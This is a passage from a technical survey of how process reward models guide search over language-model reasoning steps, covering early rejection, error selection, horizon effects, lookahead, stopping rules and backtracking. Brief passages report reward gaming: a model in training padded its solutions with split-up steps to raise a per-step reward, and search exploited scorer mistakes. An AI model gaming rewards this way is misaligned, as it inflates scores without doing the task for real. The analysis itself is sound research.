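One result seems to suggest that early scores are quite reliable. In *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025) applied PRMs partway through a single reasoning step, so that a beam search could drop weak candidates before completing the step. The correlation between the halfway score and the full-step score was 0.79 for one PRM and 0.85 for another (63% and 72% of the variance). In a further test, the correlation exceeded 0.78 after 32 tokens and 0.9 after 64.

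A simple model explains why the correlation grows. If each token adds an independent random amount to the score, with the same variance every time, the correlation between the score after $\tau$ tokens and the score after all $L$ tokens is

$$\text{corr} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau}{L}}$$

This gives 0.71 at the halfway point, somewhat less than Cheshmi and colleagues observed.

These correlations are between a PRM's scores halfway through a step and at its end, so they don't measure how well either score tracks the correctness of the answer. If a PRM overrates confident wording, it will probably do so at both points, and the two scores will agree even though both are wrong. The correlations also span only half a step, whereas the correlation of 0.37 in the Qwen test spans ten steps. They do show that when a search would act on the full-step score anyway, the half-step score can often predict that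 decision with less computation.

The accuracy of the final answers is a better test. The following results are for MATH-500, with a *Math-Shepherd* PRM and two small language models:

| Language model | Candidates | Full-step scores | After 32 tokens | After 64 tokens | After 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4 | 46.2% | 39.6% | 42.0% | 45.5% |
| Llama | 64 | 51.4% | 47.2% | 51.2% | 51.3% |
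| Qwen | 4 | 51.7% | 45.9% | 53.9% | 55.2% |
| Qwen | 64 | 58.8% | 55.6% | 59.3% | 66.1% |

Cheshmi and colleagues report that early rejection cut computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 without loss of accuracy. But rejecting candidates after 32 tokens lowered accuracy by three to seven percentage points in all four rows, and rejecting them after 64 tokens lowered it by about four points for Llama with four candidates. Qwen's gains at 128 tokens cannot come from predicting the full-step score well, because a perfect prediction would only reproduce the ordinary search. Cheshmi and colleagues suggest that dropping weak candidates early lets the search explore more alternatives.

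They also derive a limit on the risk of rejecting the best of $N$ candidates:

$$P(\text{best candidate rejected}) \leq (N-1)\,e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the best candidate's smallest expected lead over any other candidate when the early score is taken, and $\sigma$ measures the noise. With 64 candidates, the limit falls below 5% only if the lead is more than five times the noise. The derivation also assumes that the expected early scores rank the candidates in the same order as the expected final scores, which excludes the horizon effect. Cheshmi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reject the best candidate when its quality becomes apparent only late, as may happen when a model has to backtrack while writing code.

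## How search selects for scoring errors

A search that keeps the highest-scoring prefix tends to keep one whose score is too high, just as minimax carries the largest errors up to the root. If the scores of eight equally good prefixes have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score is about 0.14 too high on average. With 64 prefixes, the average error in the highest score rises to about 0.23.

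This does no harm while the prefixes are equally good. But if some can no longer lead to a correct answer, one of those may get the highest score because of a large error, and the search then discards the prefixes that could have succeeded.

### The risk in a single step

Joo and Klabjan (2026) prove a lower bound on this risk in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. Their basic case is a greedy search choosing between viable prefixes and dead ends, from which no continuation reaches the correct answer. They assume each score is the prefix's true value plus a fixed error of limited size and random noise. The noise is independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every candidate.

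Suppose that $n_v$ candidates are viable and $n_d$ are dead ends, with at least one of each. Let $\Gamma$ be the largest lead that any viable prefix has over any dead end before the noise, and let $\gamma = \Gamma/\sigma$ be the normalized gap. Then

$$P(\text{a dead end wins}) \geq \sup_a\, \Phi(a)^{n_v}\left[1 - \Phi(a+\gamma)^{n_d}\right]$$

where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $a$.

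The proof sets a threshold $a$ standard deviations above the best viable prefix's noise-free score. If every viable prefix scores below the threshold and at least one dead end scores above it, a dead end scores highest. With one viable prefix, seven dead ends, a gap of 1 and $a = 0$, the viable prefix scores below the threshold half the time. Each dead end's noise-free score is at most one standard deviation below the threshold, so each scores above it with probability at least 0.16, and at least one of the seven does so with probability at least 0.70. The two events are independent, so the risk is at least 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35.

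The "proven minimum" below uses the best value of $a$ for each case. The last column gives the exact risk if every viable prefix leads every dead end by exactly one standard deviation.

| Viable | Dead ends | Risk with a random choice | Proven minimum | Exact risk with equal leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 63 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 56 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

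Even scores this noisy are better than choosing at random. Going from eight candidates to 64 raises the risk of keeping only dead ends if all the new ones are dead ends, but lowers it if one in eight is still viable. Keeping more prefixes also helps. With one viable prefix among 64, a search that keeps the top eight loses it about 57% of the time, compared with 89% for a search that keeps only the top one.

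Joo and Klabjan also assume that scoring errors shrink toward the end of a solution, partly because of the correlations that Cinquin and colleagues measured. Those correlations would rise even with a perfect scorer, so they only weakly support the assumption, but the single-step result does not depend on it.

### When a wider search hurts

The number of viable candidate prefixes depends on the language model that writes them. If each candidate has a 5% chance of being viable, a pool of eight contains no viable candidate 66% of the time, and a pool of 64 contains none 4% of the time. Joo and Klabjan combine this risk with the risk of choosing a bad candidate. They conclude that extra candidates may not help when viable ones are rare, because most of the additions are dead ends.

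But if the leads are equal, their assumptions imply that a larger pool always makes the winner more likely to be viable, no matter how rare viable prefixes are. This is because, with normal errors of equal spread, a higher score always makes a prefix more likely to be viable, and a larger pool tends to have a higher top score.

A wider search can still hurt if the scorer greatly overrates a rare kind of dead end. Suppose 10% of candidate prefixes are viable and score 1, 89% are ordinary dead ends and score 0, and 1% are dead ends that score 2 because the scorer rewards their flaw. The search succeeds if the pool contains at least one viable prefix and no flawed ones.

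| Candidates | Chance of keeping a viable prefix |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 8 | 53% |
| 24 | 72% |
| 64 | 53% |
| 256 | 8% |

In over-optimization, extra candidates help at first, but a large enough pool almost always contains an example of the scorer's worst mistake. A wide search finds by chance the kind of mistake that the attacker against KataGo was trained to find.

Mistakes of this kind also limit Best-of-N. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) considers a scorer that simply accepts or rejects each finished answer. If a share $p$ of answers are right, and the scorer accepts a fraction $\alpha$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $\beta$ of right ones, then accuracy with many samples approaches

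$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha}$$

With $p = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0$, accuracy cannot exceed 71%, however many answers the model writes. If the scorer never accepts a wrong answer, false rejections only increase the number of samples needed to find a right one.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, propose a formula for the largest useful pool. They assume one correct candidate with a true lead of $\Delta$ over all the others, and compare this lead with the expected error of the highest-scoring wrong candidate. The lead is larger as long as the pool has no more than about

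$$\hat{n} = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

candidates. That is fewer than three when the lead equals the noise, and 16 when it is 2.33 times the noise.

One study tested beam search with three 7- to 8-billion-parameter models on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. A search of width $k$ kept $k$ prefixes and generated $k$ continuations of each. With a *Math-Shepherd* PRM, increasing the width from one to four raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral. With prefixes scored by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, Qwen's accuracy hardly changed, while Llama's fell by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9.

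The PRM results show that guided search can be useful, but the experiments stopped at width four, so they do not test the predicted decline. Noise alone would not explain the perplexity results, because under the formula's assumptions the correct candidate still wins more often than it would in a random draw, even in a pool larger than $\hat{n}$. If accuracy really falls below that of a single sample, the scorer must systematically rate wrong steps above correct ones. Llama's decline may be partly chance, since the standard error at width four was 3.4 points.

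### Errors over many steps

A greedy search has to avoid a bad choice at every step. If the risk is at least $\delta_t$ at step $t$ whatever happened before, Joo and Klabjan show that

$$P(\text{still viable after } T \text{ steps}) \leq \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\delta_t)$$

If each step carries a 5% risk of failure, the chance of success is 60% after ten steps and 36% after 20. This compounding is a form of the curse of horizon and is separate from any horizon effect.

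*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) finds a similar product for searches that can return to earlier choices, tested on logic and graph-coloring problems. Such a search can recover from a dead end with some extra work, but if it wrongly rejects a node on the only path to a solution, it never finds that solution. Either error can make beam search fail, because an overrated dead end can take a viable prefix's place and the search does not go back.

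Searching step by step also has a large advantage on long problems. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Complete attempts would succeed about once in a million. A search that samples ten candidates per step, or 200 in total, would include a right one at every step 98% of the time. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, prove a version of this advantage for a beam search that ranks prefixes by the language model's own probabilities and uses a separate reward model for finished answers.

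Their proof requires every prefix of the best answer to outscore all other prefixes of the same length by a clear margin. They construct a case where this condition fails and a beam of width one discards the best answer at least three-quarters of the time, no matter how many candidates it samples. The condition rules out the horizon effect because it ensures that the best answer's prefix always scores highest at the cut-off.

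The product of risks assumes that a dead end stays dead, but true dead ends are rare in free text. It is more realistic to give each step some chance of repairing an earlier error, as Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. Their PRM estimates two probabilities for each step: $\alpha_t$, that it breaks sound reasoning, and $\beta_t$, that it repairs reasoning with an unresolved error. If $p_t$ is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step $t$, then

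$$p_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,p_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(1-p_{t-1})$$

If each step has a 10% chance of introducing an error and errors are never repaired, $p_t$ falls to 12% after 20 steps. If each step also has a 20% chance of repairing an earlier error, $p_t$ levels off at 67%. Gan and colleagues report that beam search did 5.6% better on average with their PRM than with the one that Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered labels. The two PRMs also differ in their base models and training data, so modeling repairs may account for only part of the gain.

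### Guided search and repeated sampling

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested whether guided search keeps its advantage as the search grows. They compared beam search, guided by either a value model or a PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data, with independent attempts by two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and MATH. Both methods returned the same number of finished solutions. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

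Guided search was ahead with one solution and behind with 32 on both benchmarks. The following differences in coverage, in percentage points, are for DeepSeekMath on MATH:

| Difficulty | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
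| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

The search fell behind even though it did more work, writing eight candidate steps for each one it kept. Its deficit on level 5 problems grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points when neither the language model nor the value model had trained on problems at that level.

To find out why value-guided searches fail, Yu and colleagues examined searches that kept eight of 64 candidates at each step. They ran four rollouts from every candidate on GSM8K and 16 on MATH, and counted a candidate as valid if any rollout reached the right answer. They attributed a failure to selection if the search had valid candidates at some step but kept none of them, and to the language model if it had no valid candidates. Selection accounted for 77.1% to 88.6% of failures across models and problem sets.

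These figures probably overstate the share of failures that the value model causes. Suppose all 64 candidates are equally good, each with a 1% chance of success per rollout. With 16 rollouts each, at least one candidate will almost certainly count as valid. But there is a 28% chance that none of the eight candidates the search keeps will count as valid. That would count as a selection failure, even though the value model had no better candidates to choose.

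Two other results are better evidence against the value model. As the first pool grew to 256 candidates, valid prefixes became available for more problems, but the rate at which the value model kept one leveled off or fell. Choosing candidates almost at random instead of taking the top eight raised the chance of keeping a valid one by about 6 points on MATH and 11 on unfamiliar problems. The top eight may often resemble one another and share an error. Joo and Klabjan's noise model does not cover shared errors, because it treats random errors as independent.

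Guided search also scores lower on coverage when its answers lack variety. If a model is right 10% of the time on each of a set of problems, 32 independent attempts per problem will cover about 97% of them. A search that returned 32 versions of one approach that is right 60% of the time would cover only 60%. But the search would be far better for a user who needs one answer and cannot check it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this difference and point out that coverage is the right measure where a program can check the answers, as in formal proofs.

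Joo and Klabjan's experiments measured the accuracy of one chosen answer, and guided search did no worse against Best-of-N as the search budget grew. With two small models on four sets of problems, PRM-guided beam search beat Best-of-N in one of eight comparisons with a budget of 16 candidates and in four of eight with 64. Many of the differences were small, and two of the problem sets had only 30 problems each. All four wins at the larger budget were with Phi-3.5, which did much worse than the other model on the harder problems without guidance, although by Joo and Klabjan's argument guidance should be riskier for a weaker model.

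### Comparing Berliner's two effects

The horizon effect is more than shortsightedness because the search selects overrated lines. Berliner, and later Hyatt (2006) in the forum post *Re: What is horizon effect?*, pointed out that a program chooses the moves that hide a loss rather than just overlooking it. A search over reasoning steps also chooses by score, so it could produce a version of either of Berliner's effects.

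In the negative horizon effect, a program delays a loss until it falls beyond the search depth. The equivalent in reasoning would be a prefix that scores well because it has not yet reached the hard part. Suppose a proof needs a difficult case analysis. One prefix has correctly begun the analysis and scores 0.7, because some of its steps are hard for the scorer to evaluate. Another has only restated the problem and scores 0.95. A greedy search keeps the restatement, and at the next step it may again select a safe remark over a difficult argument.

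This risk depends on how the search combines step scores. Two steps that score 0.9 and 0.5 average 0.70, and adding three safe remarks that score 0.95 each raises the average to 0.85. The product would fall from 0.45 to 0.39. Joo and Klabjan's search used the average, while Dalal and colleagues' search used only the latest step's score, which rewards a safe remark even more. In chess, most delaying moves give up material, which limits how long the delay can last. A safe remark gives up almost nothing, so the delay could continue until the solution reaches its length limit.

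Yu and colleagues' results support part of this account by showing that high-scoring prefixes displaced others that could still have succeeded. But they did not check whether the winning prefixes already contained an error. If they did, the scorer failed to detect an error in the text it was scoring, as in the ball problem, rather than one beyond a cut-off. There is less evidence of delay that looks deliberate. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a model in training that solved a problem in 19 steps and later took 39, splitting simple additions into several parts. Part of its reward depended on the share of correct steps. This resembles delaying moves, but it happened because training changed the model, not because a search stopped too early.

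In the positive horizon effect, a program takes a small gain now instead of a larger one later. A reasoning search might do this by finishing too soon. If a model is asked for every solution of $x^2 = 9$, one attempt might end at $x = 3$ with a score of 0.8, while another, still unfinished, scores 0.7 after noting that negative numbers are possible. A search that keeps only the higher-scoring prefix would return the incomplete answer, although the other attempt would have scored higher once finished.

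This is plausible, but neither Yu and colleagues nor Joo and Klabjan measured whether guided solutions ended too early. In another loose parallel from training, *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that a model trained with PRM rewards began to write single-step answers. This happened because a flaw in how the training method compared answers penalized those with more steps, so it is not evidence that a search would stop early to get a good score.

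Minimax selects for overestimates on White's turns and underestimates on Black's, but a reasoning search has no opponent, so it selects for overestimates at every step. A language model that has put off a difficult step may also still get it right, whereas a good chess opponent will take a trapped bishop as soon as the delaying moves run out.

A delaying move in chess usually leaves the threatened piece as badly placed as before, but an extra line of reasoning may let the model find and repair a mistake. A rule that always penalized delay would therefore discard some solutions that the model was about to correct.

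## Ways to make partial scores safer to act on

A chess program can search further before acting on an unreliable score. A reasoning search can do the same by having the language model continue each candidate prefix for a few steps and then scoring the longer text. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested this method, which they call *lookahead search*, on 500 MATH problems.

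### Looking ahead

Lookahead search changes only the way beam search scores its candidates:

1. The language model proposes several next steps for each prefix in the beam.
2. From each proposal, it writes up to $k$ more steps, always taking its most likely next token.
3. The PRM scores the text at the end of this continuation.
4. The search ranks the proposals by these scores and keeps the best.

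With $k = 0$, this is ordinary beam search. A larger $k$ should reveal problems a step or two ahead, but it has the same weakness as Greenblatt's two-ply extension. If a proof has a hard case analysis ahead and the model fills the next three steps with safe remarks, a three-step lookahead ends before the case analysis.

Lookahead also takes a lot of compute. If a search considers 16 candidates for each 100-token step, it considers 160 candidates over a 1,000-token solution. Newer reasoning models write far more. In a test from *Settle* (2026), a paper on when reasoning models should stop, a small Qwen model averaged 4,809 tokens on MATH problems, or about 48 such steps.

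| Scoring method | Tokens for one problem, 10 steps | Tokens for one problem, 48 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No lookahead | 16,000 | 77,000 |
| Three steps ahead | 54,000 | 298,000 |
| One rollout to the end | 88,000 | 1.9 million |
| Eight rollouts to the end | 592,000 | 14.5 million |

In a solution of $T$ steps, running one full rollout from every candidate multiplies the amount of generation by $(T+1)/2$, a factor that grows with the length of the solution. With the same amount of generation as a three-step lookahead on the ten-step problem, Best-of-N could write 54 complete solutions instead of 16. These figures exclude the PRM's computation, which Hariri and colleagues recommend counting separately.

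Snell and colleagues compared the methods at equal sample budgets of up to 256, counting each candidate with a $k$-step lookahead as $k+1$ samples. Beam search clearly beat Best-of-N at small budgets but often fell behind it at large ones. Lookahead generally did worse than the other methods, with both $k = 1$ and $k = 3$. Snell and colleagues offer two explanations. The continuations use up samples, so a budget of 256 allows only 64 candidates at $k = 3$. A stronger search may also be better at finding the PRM's mistakes. The comparison does not separate these explanations, and only the second would count against lookahead if computation were unlimited.

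Snell and colleagues found signs that search exploited the PRM. Some solutions ended in repetitive steps with little information, and others had only one or two steps. These are the nearest examples so far of the delay and the premature finish that Berliner's two effects would produce in reasoning. However, they give examples but no counts, and filler at the end of a solution does not postpone a difficult step. It may instead give the PRM more chances to return a high final score.

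Results also varied with problem difficulty. On the two easiest of five difficulty levels, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew. On the third and fourth levels, it consistently beat Best-of-N, and on the hardest level, no method made much progress.

Later tests of step-by-step search have not strengthened the case for lookahead. Cinquin and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo tree search that continued every new branch to its end. It used far more compute than Best-of-8 and was no more accurate. Dalal and colleagues recall a 2021 result from reinforcement learning in which deeper search with learned values led to worse actions. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that whether search helps can depend on the PRM. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, search improved markedly with a larger budget under two families of PRM, but under two others, including *Math-Shepherd*, it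 did worse than taking the most common answer. Search also helped small language models more than large ones, for which Best-of-N was better.

Full rollouts are much more useful when a program can check the final answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that a few rollouts ranked candidate steps far better than a trained value model did. Without such a check, a learned model still has to judge the result, though it judges a finished solution instead of a partial one.

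### Waiting until the answer settles

Quiescence search delays evaluation until a position is quiet. Researchers trying to shorten long chains of reasoning have tried something similar. They interrupt the model, make it answer immediately, and see whether the answer still changes.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, do this every 64 tokens or so. They append a sentence in which the model suddenly has the answer, record what it writes next, and delete both before the reasoning continues. If $y_k$ is the answer at the $k$-th interruption, the agreement over the last $w$ answers is

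$$C_k = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=k-w+1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[y_j = y_k]$$

The model stops reasoning once $C_k$ reaches a threshold. Answers that contain words such as "wait" do not count. Fu and colleagues report that stopping early cuts computation by up to half with no loss of accuracy across several reasoning methods.

Other methods use a more detailed signal than the answer itself. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) stops when the model's certainty in its forced answer passes a threshold. *Think Less, Know More* (2026) compares the probabilities of the possible answers before and after a step, and stops when the change is small:

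$$IG_t = \mathrm{KL}(P_t \,\|\, P_{t-1}) = \sum_a P_t(a)\ln\frac{P_t(a)}{P_{t-1}(a)}$$

If a step moves the probabilities of two answers from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1, the change is 0.23. If it moves them only to 0.61 and 0.39, the change is 0.0002, and the model stops. This stopping rule is similar to Beal's consistency search, which accepts a score when one more ply of search hardly changes it.

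Stopping a solution early could save many tokens. In *Settle*, the forced answer became correct early and stayed correct in 87.6% of the small Qwen model's solutions, typically about a fifth of the way through. Stopping at that point would have cut the average solution from 4,809 to 2,065 tokens and raised accuracy from 94.0% to 95.4%. But finding that point requires knowing the right answer and everything the model wrote afterwards.

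Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested whether agreement can show, without hindsight, when a model can stop reasoning. They interrupted saved, complete solutions by two models to problems from MATH and two competitions, so that the stopping rules could not alter the reasoning they were tested on. None of the 3,520 agreement-based rules they tried met any of three targets fixed in advance. The targets ranged from cutting tokens by at least 10% while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy to cutting them by at least 30% while losing at most 3.5 points.

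One solution shows what goes wrong. The model gave the wrong answer, 37, at ten interruptions in a row, and a rule that required three matching answers stopped it after 256 tokens. Left alone, it went on to the correct answer, 46. Requiring more matching answers makes this rarer but uses up the savings:

| Matching answers required | Stops on an answer the model later abandons | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
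| 1 | 60% | 92% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32% |
| 24 | 7.0% | 13% |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8% |

With 12 matching answers, the rule stopped 216 times on an answer that the model would have abandoned. Stopping kept the model from reaching the right answer in 155 of these cases and from abandoning a right answer in only 16.

Mo and colleagues argue that an early answer is often a placeholder that the model produces because it is interrupted and has to answer. They asked for the answer at the same point using two wordings. In the first tenth of a solution, the two answers differed 54% of the time, compared with 16% in the final third. If the model had settled on a wrong answer, it should have given that answer under both wordings.

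A different stopping rule, DEER, met all three targets. It waits for a natural break in the reasoning, has the model write a trial answer, and stops if the model assigns that answer a high enough probability. At the setting chosen for the target with the strictest accuracy limit, it lost 0.3 points of accuracy and saved 28% of the tokens. To find out why, Mo and colleagues separately varied where the rule checks and which signal it uses. With an accuracy loss of at most one point, stopping based on agreement saved 0.2% of tokens when checked at regular intervals and 3.9% at natural breaks, while stopping based on confidence saved 13.9% at regular intervals and 28.3% at natural breaks.

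This success may depend on the problems. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) tested confidence thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 and found high failure rates on OlympiadBench even at the most cautious thresholds. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, failures became less common only when the rule saved few tokens. Their own method considers stopping only after successive steps begin to repeat one another. According to Mo and colleagues, it removed about a quarter of the tokens without losing accuracy.

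The resemblance to quiescence search is therefore limited. Quiescence search tries the moves most likely to overturn a score, whereas agreement between forced answers shows only that nothing has overturned the answer so far. In Berliner's trapped-bishop line, the piece count would also stay the same from one quiet move to the next until the bishop was lost. Beal's argument for trusting two matching estimates requires independent errors, but successive forced answers follow from nearly the same text and therefore share many errors.

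Text also has no equivalent of the full list of captures that a chess program can generate for a position, because the thought that overturns a solution could be almost anything. These methods decide when to end a single chain. A closer counterpart of quiescence search would use stability to decide when to compare the prefixes in a beam, which these experiments did not test.

### Tokens that change the outcome

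With enough rollouts, researchers can find the tokens where a solution's chance of success changes sharply. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, includes a GPT-4o solution to a MATH problem with 529 completions sampled after each token. The chance of success started at 0.31, rose sharply when the model happened to write "negative", and fell sharply at a later token. The report calls these *pivotal tokens*.

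Pivotal tokens can be likely ones, and they often involve no mistake. In one of the report's examples, multiplying both sides of an equation by each denominator in turn is just as valid as cross-multiplying, but the model is more likely to finish correctly after cross-multiplying, so the choice changes the value of the prefix.

Testing every token would be wasteful, so the report uses a search by halves:

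1. Estimate the chance of success before and after a stretch of text.
2. If the two differ by less than a chosen amount, drop the stretch.
3. Otherwise, cut it in half and repeat the test on both halves.
4. Keep any single token that still makes a large difference.

If a 256-token solution has one pivotal token and the chance of success is otherwise constant, the search estimates that chance at about ten points instead of 257. It can miss tokens whose effects cancel. If the chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and returns to 0.4 within one stretch, the estimates at the two ends match and the search skips that stretch. The developers used the method to build training data only from questions that the model answered correctly 20–80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy and very hard questions.

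A live search cannot use this method on a new problem, because each estimate requires many rollouts and a known answer. But pivotal tokens show why it matters when a search scores a partial output, even with a perfect value function. A value of 0.31 just before the word "negative" is accurate, since it averages over everything the model might write next. If the search waits one more token before scoring, it can keep a branch where that token raised the chance of a correct answer. A chess program benefits in the same way when it resolves a capture before scoring the position.

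### Going back after a bad step

Another approach is to let the search undo its choices, because some scores will mislead it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a score that arrives one step late.

A model writes a string of $H$ digits, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability. The aim is to sample each string with probability proportional to $e^m$ instead, where $m$ is its number of ones, so about 73% of the digits should be ones. The true value of a prefix is multiplied by 1.46 when the model adds a 1 and by 0.54 when it adds a 0.

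Now suppose the scorer gives each prefix the value of the prefix one digit shorter. Adding a 0 and adding a 1 then get the same score, so the search picks at random, and half the digits are ones, as though there were no scorer. After the next digit, the score does reflect whether the previous one was good, but a search that only moves forward can't use this information.

Rohatgi and colleagues use it in a method called VGB, a random walk on the tree of prefixes. From prefix $z$, the walk can return to the previous prefix or add a step $a$. The weights of these moves are

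$$\text{go back: } \hat V(z) \qquad\qquad \text{add } a\text{: } \pi(a \mid z)\,\hat V(za)$$

where $\hat V$ is the estimated value and $\pi$ is the language model's probability for the step. The walk chooses a move in proportion to its weight. It also stays where it is half the time, a technical device that ensures it settles into a stable pattern.

For the late scorer, with the weight of going back set to 1, the chances away from the two ends of the string are as follows:

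| Last digit | Weight of going back | Total weight of going on | Chance that a move goes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.46 | 41% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.54 | 65% |

The scorer still gives no help in choosing the next digit, but the walk now removes bad digits more often than good ones.

Errors in the scores of partial strings do not bias the final result. Multiplying each weight by the model's probability $\pi(z)$ of writing the prefix $z$ gives the link between $z$ and the prefix before it the same weight, $\pi(z)\hat V(z)$, in both directions. If $\hat V(z)$ is too high, the walk therefore crosses that link more often both ways. In the long run, it visits each finished answer in proportion to the model's probability for that answer times its final score, so only the final scores have to be exact.

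Errors along the way do cost time. Suppose that every estimate is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value. Up to logarithmic terms, VGB then needs about

$$H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$$

moves to come close to the intended distribution over finished answers. It may be at an unfinished prefix when it stops, so it has to run about $H$ times, although a small change to the walk brings the total back to about $H^2$. For a 100-step answer, that is on the order of 10,000 moves, compared with 100 for writing the answer straight through. In return, errors do not build up with length. In another of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, a forward-only method with a small fixed error in its scores drifts from the target in proportion to $\sqrt{H}$.

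The condition on the estimates is hard to meet for exactly the prefixes that cause a horizon effect. If a prefix has a 0.1% chance of success and the scorer gives it 0.9, the estimate is off by a factor of 900, and $900^4$ is about 650 billion. A true dead end has a value of zero, so any positive score violates the condition. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee that requires a limit only on the average error, but the number of moves then grows with $H^5$. If the final scores are also inexact, as they would be for a new mathematics problem, the walk no longer reaches the right distribution, though its errors still do not grow with length.

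VGB samples answers in proportion to their worth instead of searching for the single best one, which can help even when the value estimates are exact. Suppose a model writes 20 random binary digits. A string that starts with 1 scores about 0.002. A string that starts with 0 scores 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and otherwise scores 0. A random continuation succeeds once in 1,024 tries, so starting with 0 is worth about 0.001 on average. Greedy search therefore starts with 1 and gets the certain 0.002. This is the mistake in Berliner's positive horizon effect, where a search takes a small gain and misses a larger one. A search that chooses each digit in proportion to the model's probability times the exact value starts with 0 a third of the time. When it does, it never picks a 1 among the last ten digits, so it gets the full reward.

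The experiments used small tasks, none of which involved mathematical reasoning. In one, the model wrote strings from a three-letter alphabet and had to avoid one letter. VGB with a trained value function stayed closer to the target distribution than forward-only sampling, and its advantage grew as the strings got longer. In another artificial task, where values were much harder to learn at some positions than at others, VGB found correct answers in less time. When a small language model wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB matched the intended distribution of lengths better, with an error of 70 against 92, and did about as well on two other measures. These results support the theory, but they do not show that backtracking would help a PRM on long mathematical solutions.

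### Keeping varied prefixes

A beam search can also protect itself without moving back, by not relying on prefixes that may all share the same scoring error. Joo and Klabjan propose *maximin search*, which chooses the set of prefixes with the best guaranteed total under a limit on the errors. If $s_i$ is the score of prefix $i$ and $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of two prefixes, from 0 to 1, it keeps the set $S$ that maximizes

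$$\sum_{i \in S} s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j \in S} K_{ij}}$$

The second term is the largest total error the set could have if similar prefixes have similar errors and $B$ limits the overall size of the errors. This term covers shared mistakes, which their theorem on dead ends leaves out because it assumes independent noise.

Suppose that the search can keep two of three prefixes. A and B score 0.90 and 0.88 and are nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.95. C scores 0.80 and has a similarity of 0.1 to both. With $B = 0.5$, the choices compare as follows:

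| Prefixes kept | Total score | Penalty | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.78 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| A and C | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| B and C | 1.68 | 0.74 | 0.94 |

Ordinary beam search keeps A and B, and loses both if they share a flaw. Maximin search keeps A and C. The method has no effect when the search keeps only one prefix, because the penalty is then the same for every candidate.

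Finding the best set exactly is hard, so the program builds one greedily with some randomness, then tries swapping prefixes in and out. It measures similarity using the PRM's internal representations and sets $B$ based on how much the step scores vary within a solution. This added only 0.27% to the running time with 16 candidates.

Joo and Klabjan tested two small language models on four problem sets with budgets of 16 and 64. Maximin search had the best accuracy, or tied for it, in 14 of these 16 settings. They report average relative gains of 17–35% over ordinary PRM-guided search, but the accuracies they list for individual settings give averages of about 3–28%. The largest gains come from AIME competitions, which have only 30 problems each, so an increase from 8.9% to 16.7% means fewer than three more problems solved. The gains were 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points on the 500 MATH problems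 and −0.2 to 1.8 points on grade-school problems.

Joo and Klabjan also added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH problems. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, ordinary search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. This supports the idea that variety protects a search from bad scores. But the size of the penalty matters. Fixed values of $B$ from 0.03 to 1 gave accuracies between 71% and 78%, compared with 79% for the adaptive rule and 76% for ordinary search.

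### Scores that include their own uncertainty

Maximin search infers how far to trust the scores from their variation. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, published in May 2026, trains the PRM to estimate this directly. For each prefix, its BetaPRM returns an expected chance of success $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which is high when the PRM is sure of its estimate. Together they describe a range of plausible success rates with standard deviation

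$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

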